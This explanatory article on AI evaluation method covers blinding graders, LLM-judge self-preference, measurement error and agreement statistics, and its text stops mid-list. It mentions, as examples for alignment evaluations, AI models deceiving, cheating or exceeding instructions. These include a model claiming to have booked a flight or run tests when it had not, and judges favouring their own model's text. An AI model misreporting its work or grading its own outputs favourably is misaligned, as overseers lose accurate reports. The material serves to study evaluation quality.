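# Reproducible AI evaluations: blinding graders, randomising order, and reporting uncertainty over tasks and models

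## What is an AI evaluation, and what does it mean to reproduce one?

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or how it tends to behave. Evaluators give the model a set of tasks, score its output, and draw conclusions from the scores. Developers run evaluations before they release a model, government institutes run them to judge its risks, and researchers and buyers use the published scores to compare models. Most of the models tested are large language models (LLMs), which produce text and can also run code or browse the web when software connects them to tools.

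Evaluations are experiments, as Miller pointed out in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), but the people who write about them have largely ignored what other sciences know about planning and analysing experiments. An experimental result is reproducible if others can check and repeat it, and scientists trust such results more. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026) that consistent practices for validity, transparency and reproducibility in AI evaluation were only beginning to emerge.

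### From a task to a published number

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses as an illustration SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks) made of programming problems. Each task is an issue reported in a popular Python project. The harness, the software around the model, supplies the issue and the project's files, runs the model's commands and collects the result. One attempt by one model at one task is a trial. The grader, in this case a program, then runs the project's tests, and the attempt passes only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking the others. A pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, and the reported score is the average over all tasks, written as a percentage.

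That score applies to a model under one condition, meaning the full set of test settings: the prompt, tools, harness, reasoning effort (how much the model works through a problem before answering), safeguards, model version and the provider whose servers run it. Changing the harness may change the score, even though the model's name in the table stays the same.

Evaluators also choose the grader. A program is cheap and gives the same verdict every time, but it can reject a valid answer that its writer did not foresee. A person can recognise such an answer, but is slower and costs more. A language model used as a grader, called an LLM judge, can grade large amounts of free text, but its verdicts vary between runs and evaluators have to calibrate it against people. Anthropic gives an example in which the written criteria fell short. Its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy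 that served the customer better than the expected solution to a flight-booking problem, but it failed the task as written. A grader can also check the wrong evidence, for example by accepting a model's statement that it has booked a flight when the booking database holds no reservation.

Even the last step, turning scores into a single figure, involves a choice. Suppose a model has a 75% chance of succeeding at a task on each independent trial. Over three trials, it has about a 42% chance of succeeding every time and about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. A developer of a customer-service product may care most about the 42%, and a programmer who can throw away bad drafts about the 98%, so readers need to know which measure a table shows.

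SWE-bench Verified is a capability evaluation, which measures what a model can do. An alignment evaluation measures how a model tends to behave, such as whether it deceives, cheats or exceeds its instructions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, calls this a "propensity evaluation" in its guide *Best Practice*. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the consortium MLCommons, tests how a model tends to respond to hazardous requests. Evaluators send the model requests that touch on twelve kinds of hazard, including hate speech, self-harm and violent crime, and a grader decides whether each reply is unsafe.

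No test suite can settle that question, and only a few cases matter. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three LLM judges rate 141 replies from four models to 36 AILuminate requests. About 94% of the ratings were "safe". The judges' disagreement was in the remaining 6%, over whether a refusal was adequate.

### Three aims of reproduction

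Reproducing an evaluation can mean recomputing, rerunning or generalising it. Recomputing it means applying the same analysis to the same data and getting the same number. Rerunning it means having the model attempt the tasks again and getting a number that differs from the old one by no more than chance would explain. Generalising it means showing that the conclusion holds for tasks or models that the first evaluators did not test.

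The established terms don't help much in telling these apart. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), a report from the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, defines work as reproducible if the same data and tools give the same result, robust if a different analysis of the same data does, and replicable if different data do. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) calls a result replicable when an independent group obtains it with materials the group made itself. A team that rewrites the code but keeps the data is therefore testing robustness under the NeurIPS definitions, but comes closest to testing replicability under the ACM's. The division into technical, statistical and conceptual replicability, which goes back to *Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health* (2019), is closer to the three aims.

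One small study shows how far the aims can come apart. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, asked eight open models to list the rules and conditions contained in a prompt, repeated each identical request two to five times, and ranked the models by how well their repeated answers agreed. Sarkar then audited the ranking:

- Recomputing it requires the rule for merging results from several rounds of testing. A second, equally defensible rule changed four of the eight rows and moved the headline figure by 7 percentage points, with no change in any model's output.
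- Rerunning it as specified is no longer possible, because four of the eight models disappeared from the hosting service within ten weeks.
- To see whether it generalises, Sarkar drew new sets of prompts at random from the old ones and ranked the models again each time. The last-placed model stayed last in 99% of the draws, but the first-placed model kept its place in only 68%. It had completed just three prompts.

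Larger efforts to rerun published work have met similar obstacles. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, started from 85 articles at two 2024 software-engineering conferences. Eighteen used OpenAI models and seemed to come with complete code and data, but only five were complete enough to run. The team repeated those five many times and checked whether the original figures fell within the range expected to contain 95% of results. None reproduced fully, two seemed to reproduce in part, and three did not reproduce. The sample covers one provider and one field, so the proportions may not carry over to evaluations generally, though the causes (missing files, changing models) are not unique to software engineering. In *CARE-MH* (2026), a study of mental-health benchmarks, one earlier benchmark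 reproduced well and another deviated, probably because the models now offered under the old names behave differently from those originally tested.

NIST's *New Report* (February 2026) names the distinction between rerunning and generalising over tasks. Benchmark accuracy is the expected performance on exactly the tasks in a benchmark, while generalised accuracy is the expected performance on the wider population of tasks that the benchmark samples. Evaluators often report one percentage without deciding which they mean. Benchmark accuracy is enough if the benchmark consists of the exact problems someone needs solved. Usually the benchmark is a sample and readers care about the tasks outside it, so they need generalised accuracy.

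Success at one aim is weak evidence of success at another. A faulty grading program returns the same wrong score however often someone reruns it on the stored outputs. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that large projects in the social and behavioural sciences found reproducibility, robustness and replicability almost uncorrelated. In one of those projects, 74% of reanalyses reached the original qualitative conclusion, but only 34% came close to the original estimate. Repetition of any kind also doesn't establish that a measurement is correct. When Sarkar checked the models' lists against known correct annotations, ranking the models by consistency gave a different order from ranking them by accuracy.

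### Where the variation comes from

A rerun can give a different result for many reasons, and each also limits what we can conclude from the first result. The main reasons follow.

- Tasks: a benchmark holds one sample of the questions that its makers might have chosen, and another sample could have been easier or harder for a given model.
- Trials: a model that solves a task once may fail it the next time, even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove chance from its choice of words.
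- Graders: two judges may score the same output differently, and so may one LLM judge on two occasions.
- Order: the place of an answer in a list can affect both the model that chooses among the answers and the grader that compares them.
- Conditions: a new prompt, tool, harness or reasoning effort can alter the result, and so can a provider that serves the same model with a shorter context or at lower numerical precision.
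- Choice of models: a claim about models in general rests on the few that someone tested, and a different few might have pointed another way.

Which of these matters most depends on the evaluation. Messing estimated how much each contributes to the uncertainty of an average score. In the AILuminate data, differences between the three judges made up 43.8% of the variance (the square of the spread), and disagreement between judges over particular replies added another 16.7%. The wording of the prompt contributed less than 0.5%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with an answer key and no judge, 72.2% came from differences between questions within the same subject category. An evaluator with money for more model calls should spend it on more judges for AILuminate and more questions for MMLU. Three judges are weak evidence about judges in general, but the pattern held when Messing left out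 each one in turn.

### Standard error and confidence interval

To judge whether two scores are compatible, evaluators need to measure how much a score would vary by chance. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example in which two models answer 100 true-or-false questions. One gets 50 right and the other 52, and both give the same answers every time. Rerunning these questions will always return 50 and 52, but the questions are only a sample from a larger pool. With another 100 from that pool, the first model might get 46 or 55 right, because the new set would happen to contain fewer or more questions it can answer. Its score would typically move by about five, so a two-point lead could easily be due to which questions were drawn.

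The standard error estimates how much a score would typically vary if the evaluation were repeated with a fresh sample. Halving it takes about four times as many independent tasks.

A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. The usual 95% interval extends about two standard errors to either side of the score, which gives roughly 40 to 60 for the model with 50 correct answers. The 95% is the method's long-run success rate. If a hundred teams each drew their own questions and computed an interval, about 95 of the intervals would contain the model's true accuracy on the whole pool. No team could tell from its own data whether its interval was one of the five or so that missed.

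An interval reflects only the sources of variation included in its calculation. An interval based on repeated trials on fixed tasks describes uncertainty about benchmark accuracy and may be far too narrow for generalised accuracy; NIST notes that some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. Leaving out variation from judges and prompts also makes the interval too narrow. In Messing's safety and political-ideology data, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that accounted for the whole procedure. Adding tasks makes this problem worse, because the interval keeps narrowing while the error from using a single judge or prompt stays the same.

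### Two invented models

Suppose evaluators compare two models, A and B. The models and all their results are invented. Each model attempts the same 120 tasks five times, for a total of 600 trials per model. The tasks fall into 30 families of four, and tasks in the same family share a source, like four questions about one text. For the alignment evaluation, each model also runs once through 200 scenarios that give it an opportunity to misbehave, and an LLM judge flags the transcripts in which it finds misconduct.

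| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on the 120 tasks | 62% | 55% |
| Standard deviation of the task averages | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Scenarios flagged, out of 200 | 6 | 0 |

A task average is a model's success rate over its five trials at one task, from 0 to 1. The standard deviation measures how widely these averages scatter around the overall score. A standard deviation of 0.40 is large for values between 0 and 1, and it reflects that each model solves many tasks nearly every time and fails many others nearly every time. Largely the same tasks are hard for both models. Their averages across the 120 tasks have a correlation of 0.6, where 1 would mean a perfect linear relation and 0 would mean none.

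A reader would need to answer several questions before concluding from this table that A is the more capable model and B the safer one. Is A's seven-point lead larger than chance would produce with another 120 tasks, given that the tasks come in families? Was the judge blinded to which model produced each transcript, and would a careful person have flagged the same six? How often could B misbehave without any misbehaviour appearing in 200 single runs? If both differences are real, are they evidence about capable models in general, or only about A and B?

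## Does it matter whether the grader knows which model wrote an answer?

Yes, a model's name at the top of a transcript can raise or lower the grade of the text below it. Blinding a grader means hiding which model or condition produced an output. Removing the name prevents the label from affecting the grade, but the text may still carry the model's habits of wording, layout and argument. A grader may recognise those habits, or may simply favour them because they match its own.

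Bias from a model's style matters most when an LLM judge grades its own model's outputs. The judge shows self-preference if it rates those outputs higher than other judges do. In the invented comparison, this would be a worry if the judge that flagged six of Model A's transcripts and none of Model B's were Model B or a closely related model.

### What a label does to a score

The simplest test is to change the model name on a text without changing the text. Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) ran this test with ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*. Each model wrote a short blog post for each of ten titles, then judged all 30 posts without labels, with true labels, and with two sets of false labels. The models voted for the best post for each title and rated every post for coherence,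 informativeness and conciseness. Changing the labels moved the votes by up to 50 percentage points and the ratings by up to 12. Claude gave its own posts 60% of its votes when they were labelled correctly, but 18% when they were labelled as Gemini's.

The study used only ten titles, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. Its figures also don't fit its claim that judges favoured text labelled as their own. Gemini gave its own posts 11% of its votes when they were correctly labelled and 51% when they were labelled as Claude's. Because the labels were real model names, the design can't separate the effect of a judge thinking a text is its own from the effect of the named model's reputation.

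Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, separated them by never naming a model and by replacing written answers with material that has no prose style. Ten models each made 30 selections of the 20 most useful story ingredients from a fixed pool of 200 one-sentence descriptions. The same models then rated all 300 selections blind, from 1 to 7, on four qualities, including originality and coherence. The researchers used these ratings to build 40 pairs for each judge, matching one of its own selections with another model's selection that it had rated about equally. The judge then rated both again, sometimes labelled "your own selection" and sometimes labelled as the work of "another language model".

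Judges scored a selection 0.43 points higher on average when it was labelled "own" than when it was labelled "other", whoever had made it. All ten judges favoured the "own" label. Six of them scored selections labelled "own" higher than they had when blind, and selections labelled "other" lower. When the test was repeated on research proposals that a separate model had rewritten in a common style, the effect shrank to 0.20 points on a ten-point scale. In that test, the "own" label raised scores for novelty and lowered them for feasibility.

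Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models write 4,800 statements on 24 contested topics. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement under ten descriptions of the source, for a total of 192,000 ratings. Three of the four agreed less with a statement when the prompt presented it as their own, the opposite of what Chae and colleagues found. Nationality had the largest effect. Attributing statements to "a person from China" lowered DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement by about 6 points overall and by 24 points on international politics. Its agreement with one statement in favour of Taiwan's sovereignty fell from 85% when the author was "a person" to 0% when the author was "a person from China". The model's explanation was that a Chinese author should hold Beijing's position.

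The opposite signs need not conflict, because a judge can rate an essay's quality highly and still disagree with its opinion. The smallest effects in this study are the more relevant ones for comparing models. Describing the author as an LLM, instead of giving no source, changed average agreement by less than one point for each of the four judges.

A label's effect changes in size and even direction with the judge, the name and the question asked, so evaluators can't correct for it afterwards by subtracting a fixed amount. Leaving the label out is easy and avoids the problem.

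### What remains when the names are gone

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works. Eight models, two each from the OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen families, answered 620 questions that US physicians had submitted to the medical platform OpenEvidence. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, including its own. The judges saw no names, and the team randomised the order of answers separately for each judge and question to guard against position bias, a grader's tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the list.

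The main measure, Answer Rank Bias, compares the ranks that one and the same answer gets from different judges:

$$D_{jq} = \frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{k \neq j} r_{kqj} - r_{jqj}$$

Here *J* is the number of judges, and *r* with subscripts *kqj* is the rank that judge *k* gives to model *j*'s answer to question *q*. The formula subtracts the rank given by the model's own judge from the average rank given by the other judges. Rank 1 is best, so a positive result means the model's own judge puts the answer closer to the top than the other judges do on average.

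Suppose seven outside judges rank an answer by Model A at 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 and 5, an average of 4, and Model A ranks its own answer 2nd. The Answer Rank Bias is 4 − 2 = 2 positions. If all eight judges rank the answer 1st, the bias is 1 − 1 = 0, so writing good answers doesn't in itself raise a model's bias score.

The judges were instructed not to infer who wrote each answer, but on average they ranked their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the outside judges did (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26). The largest possible difference was seven positions. All eight judges showed the effect, which ranged from 0.32 positions for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

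Measuring bias only by how highly each judge ranked its own answers would have wrongly singled out Claude Opus 5. It ranked its answers above 99.4% of competitors, more than any other judge, but the outside judges also ranked them near the top, so its bias was only 0.97 positions. GPT-5.6 Sol placed its own answers above 89.5% of competitors but was more biased, giving them an average rank of about 1.7, compared with about 4.7 from the rest of the panel. Scores on the written criteria can also mislead. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than outside judges did, yet ranked them 2.2 positions higher, which can happen when a judge marks everything strictly.

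For 200 of the questions, the team then labelled every answer with the name of the model that wrote it. Self-preference fell from 1.24 positions to 1.15, a change of −0.094 (95% interval −0.148 to −0.040). Most of the self-preference must therefore come from something in the answers.

Names could still bias the rankings, because Answer Rank Bias measures only the difference between how a model's own judge and the other judges rank its answers. If a famous name led every judge to rank an answer two places higher, Answer Rank Bias would stay the same, but the ranking of models would change.

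The effect was just as large (1.26 positions) when the judges ranked 100 of the questions on overall quality, without written criteria, and about half as large (0.53 to 0.62 positions) in 200 consultations with a simulated patient. However, each model answered only once and each judge ranked only once per setting, and the physicians' blinded review was unfinished. The study therefore shows that these judges disagree with the rest of the panel about their own work, but it can't show who is right.

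### Favouritism or ordinary error?

Other researchers have found much less self-preference, or none. In the blind part of an experiment by Chae and colleagues, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections a higher average score than other models' selections. But models that selected well got high scores from nearly every judge, so the team used a statistical model to adjust for each judge's severity and the quality of each selector and selection. After this adjustment, they estimated that judges scored their own selections 0.18 points higher (95% interval 0.13 to 0.23). Without Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, the estimate was 0.003 points (−0.05 to 0.06).

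The result depends heavily on dropping two judges, both of which had put at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores for every quality. Such a judge hardly tells good from bad. If its own selections happen to be weak, it will score them above what the other judges' ratings predict, and the statistical model will count the excess as self-preference. The researchers also refitted the model with all ten judges, letting the effect differ from judge to judge, and again found no significant average effect. But the judges varied widely around that average, with a spread of 0.41 to 0.63 points, so an average near zero is compatible with some judges favouring their own work and others marking it down.

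Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that earlier studies mistook a judge's errors for bias. A model that fails a maths problem is also likely to miss the error in a wrong solution, whoever wrote it. They take questions that the judge got wrong and measure how much probability it gives to its own wrong answer when choosing between that and a better one. They then substitute another model's wrong answer and measure again. They count only the difference between the two probabilities as self-preference.

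On maths problems, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers a probability of 33% and other models' wrong answers, used as the control, about 38%, so it showed no self-preference. Qwen2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers 54% and other models' about 34%, a gap of about 20 points, though on only 20 questions. Across reproductions of four earlier studies, with 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for about 90% of the apparent self-preference. Most of the judges were models from 2024 or earlier.

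Random error could also explain part of the clinical result. A judge that ranked eight answers at random would place its own at position 4.5 on average. The outside judges placed the two Qwen models' answers at about 6.6 and 7.0, so a little randomness in the Qwen judges' rankings would move their own answers up towards the middle and look like self-preference. Random error doesn't explain the result for GPT-5.6 Sol, which ranked its own answers at 1.7, well above the middle. The six judges outside the Qwen family average 1.45 positions of self-preference, more than the average for the whole panel.

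Shared opinion is harder to rule out. A model that considers one drug the right choice will recommend it as an author and reward it as a judge. Whether this counts as bias depends on whether the drug is the right choice, and the missing physicians' review would help settle that. An evaluator who used GPT-5.6 Sol as the only judge would get a distorted table in either case, unless Sol was right and the seven others were wrong.

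#### Why the studies disagree

Differences in style are one possible explanation. The clinical judges read full answers, while the judges of story ingredients saw fixed sentences that no model had written. A simple classifier could still identify which model had made a selection 51% of the time, against 10% by chance, yet the judges showed no average preference for their own selections. This suggests that much of what judges respond to is in the prose. But Roytburg and colleagues also used full answers, and most of the effect disappeared, so style can't be the whole explanation. Length doesn't explain the rest. In the clinical data, a doubling of length was associated with a gain of 1.3 places, but judges showed less self-preference when their own answers were longer than usual.

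The best evidence that recognising its own text can make a judge prefer it comes from a training experiment. In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) trained three models to identify their own text, then used them as judges on a different set of instructions. After training on pairs of chat responses, GPT-OSS 20B ranked its own text 0.76 places higher than before, and Qwen 3.0 30B ranked its own 0.45 places higher. Llama 3.1 8B mostly ranked its own text lower. The researchers also trained GPT-OSS to claim Qwen's text as its own, and it then ranked Qwen's text 1.14 places higher. Greater sensitivity to style alone would not explain why the preference followed the claimed author. These judges were specially trained, however, so the experiment doesn't measure how much recognition contributes to an ordinary judge's preference.

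The type of task alone explains little of the self-preference. In Roytburg and colleagues' data, the control removed 99% of apparent self-preference in maths, 89% in coding and 68% on questions about truthfulness, so more of it may remain on open-ended tasks. But news summaries don't fit that pattern, because GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favoured their own inferior summaries less than other models' inferior ones. Nor does the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, where several judges kept a clear self-preference. Within medicine, bias varied far more between judges than between specialties, where the average ranged from 0.91 positions in radiology to 1.54 in family medicine.

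The methods also measure different things. Ansari and colleagues compare different judges on the same answer, which controls for the answer's quality, while Roytburg and colleagues vary the answer given to a single judge, which controls for the judge's difficulty with the question. Neither team applied both controls to the same outputs, and their judges are about two years apart, so the disagreement is unresolved. The evidence does support the more modest claim that some current judges favour their own model's text by a large margin without being told whose it is, while others hardly do. An evaluator can't know in advance which kind a given judge will be.

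### Human graders

Psychologists have long known that the supposed source of a message changes how people judge it, as Germani and Spitale note. There is less evidence about people who grade AI outputs. Chae and colleagues cite *Label effects*, a 2026 paper by Sun and colleagues on how both humans and LLM judges rely on labels when deciding whether to trust a text. Trusting a text is not the same as scoring it, but there is no good reason to assume that human graders are unaffected by a famous model name.

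In *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery*, Okabe, Kishida and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of an AI system that proposes crystals, one steered by experts' preferences and one not. A rater saw diagrams of two crystals side by side, in random left–right order, without knowing which version had produced which. The team repeated some pairs without warning to check whether the rater was consistent. Nobody looked at the results until all the votes were in.

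The rater preferred the steered version in 65% of the comparisons that were not ties, while the steered version had the better numerical score in 57% of the same comparisons. The gap may reflect expertise that the score doesn't capture, as the paper argues. But the rater was one of the authors, and someone who knows what steering should do to a diagram may be able to tell which version was steered, even when the order is random.

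### How to blind a grader

For the invented comparison, the evaluators could proceed as follows with the 400 transcripts, 200 from each model.

1. Save the originals and work on a copy. Remove model and provider names, file names, timestamps, response times and token counts. Then search the text for places where a model identifies itself, including less obvious ones such as the signature that a coding agent leaves on its changes. Put the same neutral placeholder in each place and log every edit.
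2. Give each transcript its own random code. A single code for each model, such as "System X", would let a grader form an opinion of System X after twenty transcripts and carry it into the next 180.
3. Leave the key with someone who doesn't grade, write the criteria or settle disputed scores. That person opens it once the scores are final.
4. Choose judges from outside the families of both tested models, and use more than one family. In the clinical study, judges ranked their family's two answers 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. This figure includes each judge's rating of its own answer, so it doesn't prove favouritism towards a sibling model, but it gives no reason to take the risk. Ansari and colleagues also recommend reporting each judge's results separately.
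5. After scoring, ask each grader to guess which model produced each transcript, and report how often the guesses were right.

In the November 2025 AlphaGalileo press release *AI evaluates texts without bias—until source is revealed*, Germani and Spitale also recommend an easy trial run, which is to grade the same items with and without a stated source. If the scores change, the judge is sensitive to labels, and any name left in after the first step could have affected the result.

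### A blinding audit

The judge should guess which model wrote each answer in a separate session after the scores are final, because guessing earlier may influence the grades. Suppose the judge in the invented comparison is told only that there were two models, is given a short description of each, and guesses as follows.

| | Judge guesses A | Judge guesses B |
|---|---|---|
| 200 transcripts from Model A | 118 | 82 |
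| 200 transcripts from Model B | 86 | 114 |

The guesses are right 232 times out of 400, or 58%. If they are independent, the 95% interval runs from about 53% to 63%, which excludes the 50% expected by chance, so the blinding did not fully hide which model wrote each answer.

The evaluators next need to find out what the judge based its guesses on. St. Amand and colleagues found that models tend to attribute to themselves the text they rate as better, and that when they judged pairs of texts, their guesses about authorship closely tracked their preferences. A judge can therefore guess well without recognising either model's style, because one model's outputs are better. Similarly, this judge might assign every transcript with misconduct to whichever model sounds less careful.

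A partial check is to leave out the transcripts that the judge flagged. Suppose it attributed all six to Model A. Without them it is right 226 times out of 394, or 57%, so its success doesn't depend on the misconduct. The ordinary transcripts probably still contain clues to which model wrote them. Human graders can help to find these clues by saying what made them recognise a model. If several mention, say, one model's habit of ending with a numbered plan, the evaluators know what to look at.

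A leak does not prove that the scores are wrong, but the evaluators could check its effect by having a judge from another model family grade the same 400 transcripts. If the second judge flags the same six, the leak probably had little effect on the comparison. If it flags two of A's transcripts and three of B's, the original six-to-nil result depended on the choice of judge, and the evaluators should not present it as a difference between the models. People then have to read the disputed transcripts to decide which verdicts are right.

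If a grader can guess which model wrote an answer no better than chance, it probably didn't deliberately reward or punish a model it had identified. But it may still favour familiar phrasing without being able to name the source, and asking it about authorship won't detect that. When the grader also wrote some of the outputs, Answer Rank Bias is the better check because it measures the effect on the ranking.

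### What stripping style can destroy

When an audit fails, one remedy is to have another model rewrite all the outputs in one style. Chae and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, which was not one of the judges, to rewrite the research proposals in their study this way. This method suits an experiment on judges, but in an evaluation of the models that wrote the text, it changes the text being evaluated.

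A rewriter can correct a mistake, introduce one, or turn "this may work" into "this works". Length is particularly difficult to handle because judges may favour a long answer partly for its padding and partly for its useful detail, and a rewriter that cuts every answer to the same length removes both. In medicine, citations and dosage tables also vary with a model's style, but a judge should consider them when assessing source quality or completeness.

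Alignment evaluations allow even less rewriting. Whether a transcript shows deception can depend on one sentence, such as whether the model wrote that it had run the tests or that it expected them to pass. A paraphrase that blurs this difference would destroy the evidence. Even removing self-identification goes too far if the scenario tests whether a model admits to being an AI.

Rewriting answers may not remove self-preference, either. Earlier work used synonyms and paraphrases to hide authorship from judges in a reading-comprehension task. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated that setup with their control for ordinary error, two of the three judges showed no self-preference to begin with, and about a fifth of the third judge's apparent self-preference remained. If a judge votes for its own answers less often after paraphrasing, the change may therefore have little to do with favouritism.

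It is safer to grade the originals, with only names and metadata removed, and to use rewriting as a side test. The evaluators can have a model from a third family rewrite a random sample of perhaps 50 transcripts, and ask a person to check that each rewrite keeps the original meaning. The judge then grades both versions. If the gap between Models A and B is smaller in the rewrites than in the originals, style was contributing to it, and the evaluators have to decide whether that style is part of what their readers want from a model.

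## How are a grader's remaining errors measured and counted?

Hiding the model's name removes one cause of wrong grades, but a blinded judge can still misread a transcript, apply a criterion too strictly, or miss misconduct that its instructions don't mention. In the invented comparison, the judge flagged 6 of Model A's 200 transcripts, a rate of 3.0%, with a standard 95% interval of about 1.4% to 6.4%. That interval doesn't account for the judge's mistakes, because the calculation treats every flag as real misconduct and every other transcript as clean.

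To account for the grader's errors, evaluators have to compare some of its verdicts with more reliable ones, usually from people, and use the error rates they find when calculating the final figure.

### Random and systematic error

A grader's error is random if grading the same output again could give a different verdict, and systematic if the grader tends to repeat the error. Regrading stored outputs can reveal only random errors.

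Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, ran such a test on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with marking criteria written by physicians. They took answers from OpenAI's o3, had another model insert a single clinical error into a copy of each, and had GPT-4.1 score both versions. The original won, tied or lost in each of 1,921 pairs. The team repeated the grading on another day, with the temperature at zero both times, and the verdict stayed the same for 86.9% of the pairs. The original won 30.1% of pairs the first time and 31.2% the second, so the changes largely cancelled out.

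GPT-4.1 made a much larger systematic error in the same experiment. In more than half of the pairs, it gave both versions the same score, and it did so in both rounds. Clinicians who reviewed nine of the inserted dosage errors agreed that every one could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment. Yet GPT-4.1 scored the original higher in only about 20% of the pairs with a dosage error. A grader can't check a dose against criteria that don't mention it.

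Random error varies considerably between judges. In *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), four OpenAI models each graded the same 23 students' programming notebooks five times. GPT-4.1's total stayed the same across all five rounds for 65.2% of the students, compared with 13.0% for GPT-5, which can't run at temperature zero. The procedure around the judge can add more variation. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8% across 23 runs of the same 95 tasks from LiveMCPBench, a test of tool use. The benchmark's default judge writes new criteria for every task in every run. Variation in the tested model may also contribute to the spread, but evaluators could remove one source by writing the criteria once and reusing them.

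Random errors cancel out in an average only if false alarms and misses are about equally common, which is seldom true when the behaviour is rare. If 196 of 200 transcripts don't contain the behaviour, the judge can raise a false alarm on 196 of them but miss a real case on only four, so even purely random mistakes will mostly push the count up.

A second judge can reveal a systematic difference in how graders score. In *Benchmark Factory* (2026), a grader from another model family ranked the tested agents in the same order as the first but scored them about 11.5 points higher. In *MLIRBench* (2026), the nine models gained between 1.2 and 6.7 points when GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-5.4 Mini judged the same 900 responses, and the top three kept their order. A reader who wants only a ranking may be able to ignore such shifts, but they matter for a pass mark or a misconduct rate.

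Errors can also come from outside the judge. The evaluation code in *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge* (2026) at first counted replies it couldn't read as "criteria not met", which lowered scores without any warning.

### Checking a judge against people

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. In the invented comparison, people would grade a random sample of both models' transcripts without seeing the model names or the judge's verdicts.

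If about 2% of transcripts contain misconduct, a random sample of 100 will contain about two cases, too few to show how often the judge misses misconduct. The evaluators therefore add transcripts from earlier tests in which models misbehaved more often. Suppose people grade 250 transcripts in total, and the judge's verdicts on them are as follows.

| People's verdict | Judge flags | Judge passes |
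|---|---|---|
| Misconduct (50 transcripts) | 45 | 5 |
| Clean (200 transcripts) | 2 | 198 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the judge flags, here 45 out of 50, or 0.90 (95% interval 0.79 to 0.96). Specificity is the share of clean cases that it passes, here 198 out of 200, or 0.99 (0.964 to 0.997).

The judge and the people agree on 243 of the 250 transcripts, or 97%, but some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa removes it:

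$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if both graders kept their overall flagging rates but assigned flags independently. In this sample the expected agreement is 69%, so kappa is 0.91. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Adjusting for chance matters most when misconduct is rare. If 2% of transcripts contained misconduct, a judge that passed every transcript would agree with people 98% of the time, but its kappa would be 0.

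Kappa also depends on how common the behaviour is. With the same sensitivity and specificity, this judge would have a kappa of only about 0.76 on Model A's transcripts, where misconduct is rarer than in the sample. Farrow and colleagues had a similar problem with their clinicians. On the 81 pairs whose inserted error was a plainly wrong fact or instruction, two reviewers agreed 84% of the time, but a version of kappa was only 0.29 (interval −0.01 to 0.57) because most answers were "yes". Evaluators should therefore report sensitivity and specificity alongside any agreement score.

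#### When people are wrong

Human verdicts contain errors too. In the study by Farrow and colleagues, twelve clinical reviewers judged whether an inserted error could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment. Two reviewers saw each of 117 pairs and agreed on 69.2%. They always agreed about dosage errors but agreed about invented evidence only 22% of the time. In one dispute over a fabricated citation attached to a correct statistic, one reviewer thought the citation might persuade a patient to accept treatment, while the other thought the patient already had enough information to decide.

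A judge's agreement with people is hard to interpret without knowing how well people agree with one another. The two-model judge panel in *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge* matched physicians' HealthBench labels 82.5% of the time. That would be a good result if physicians matched one another's labels about as often, but a poor one if they nearly always agreed.

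For rare behaviours, a few human mistakes can change the conclusion. Suppose people miss misconduct in two more of the 200 transcripts they labelled clean, and the judge correctly flags both. These flags would count as false alarms and lower the measured specificity from 0.99 to 0.98, which would halve Model A's corrected rate, calculated below. At least two people should grade each transcript independently, and they should reread every transcript where the judge's grade differs from theirs.

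### Choosing a grading method

Expert grades also let evaluators compare ways of setting up a judge. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, tested five methods with five models:

- giving the judge the whole rubric (the marking criteria) in one prompt;
- having a model rewrite the rubric in more detail first;
- scoring each required item in a separate call;
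- splitting the rubric into weighted subcriteria;
- tuning the prompt automatically on synthetic examples.

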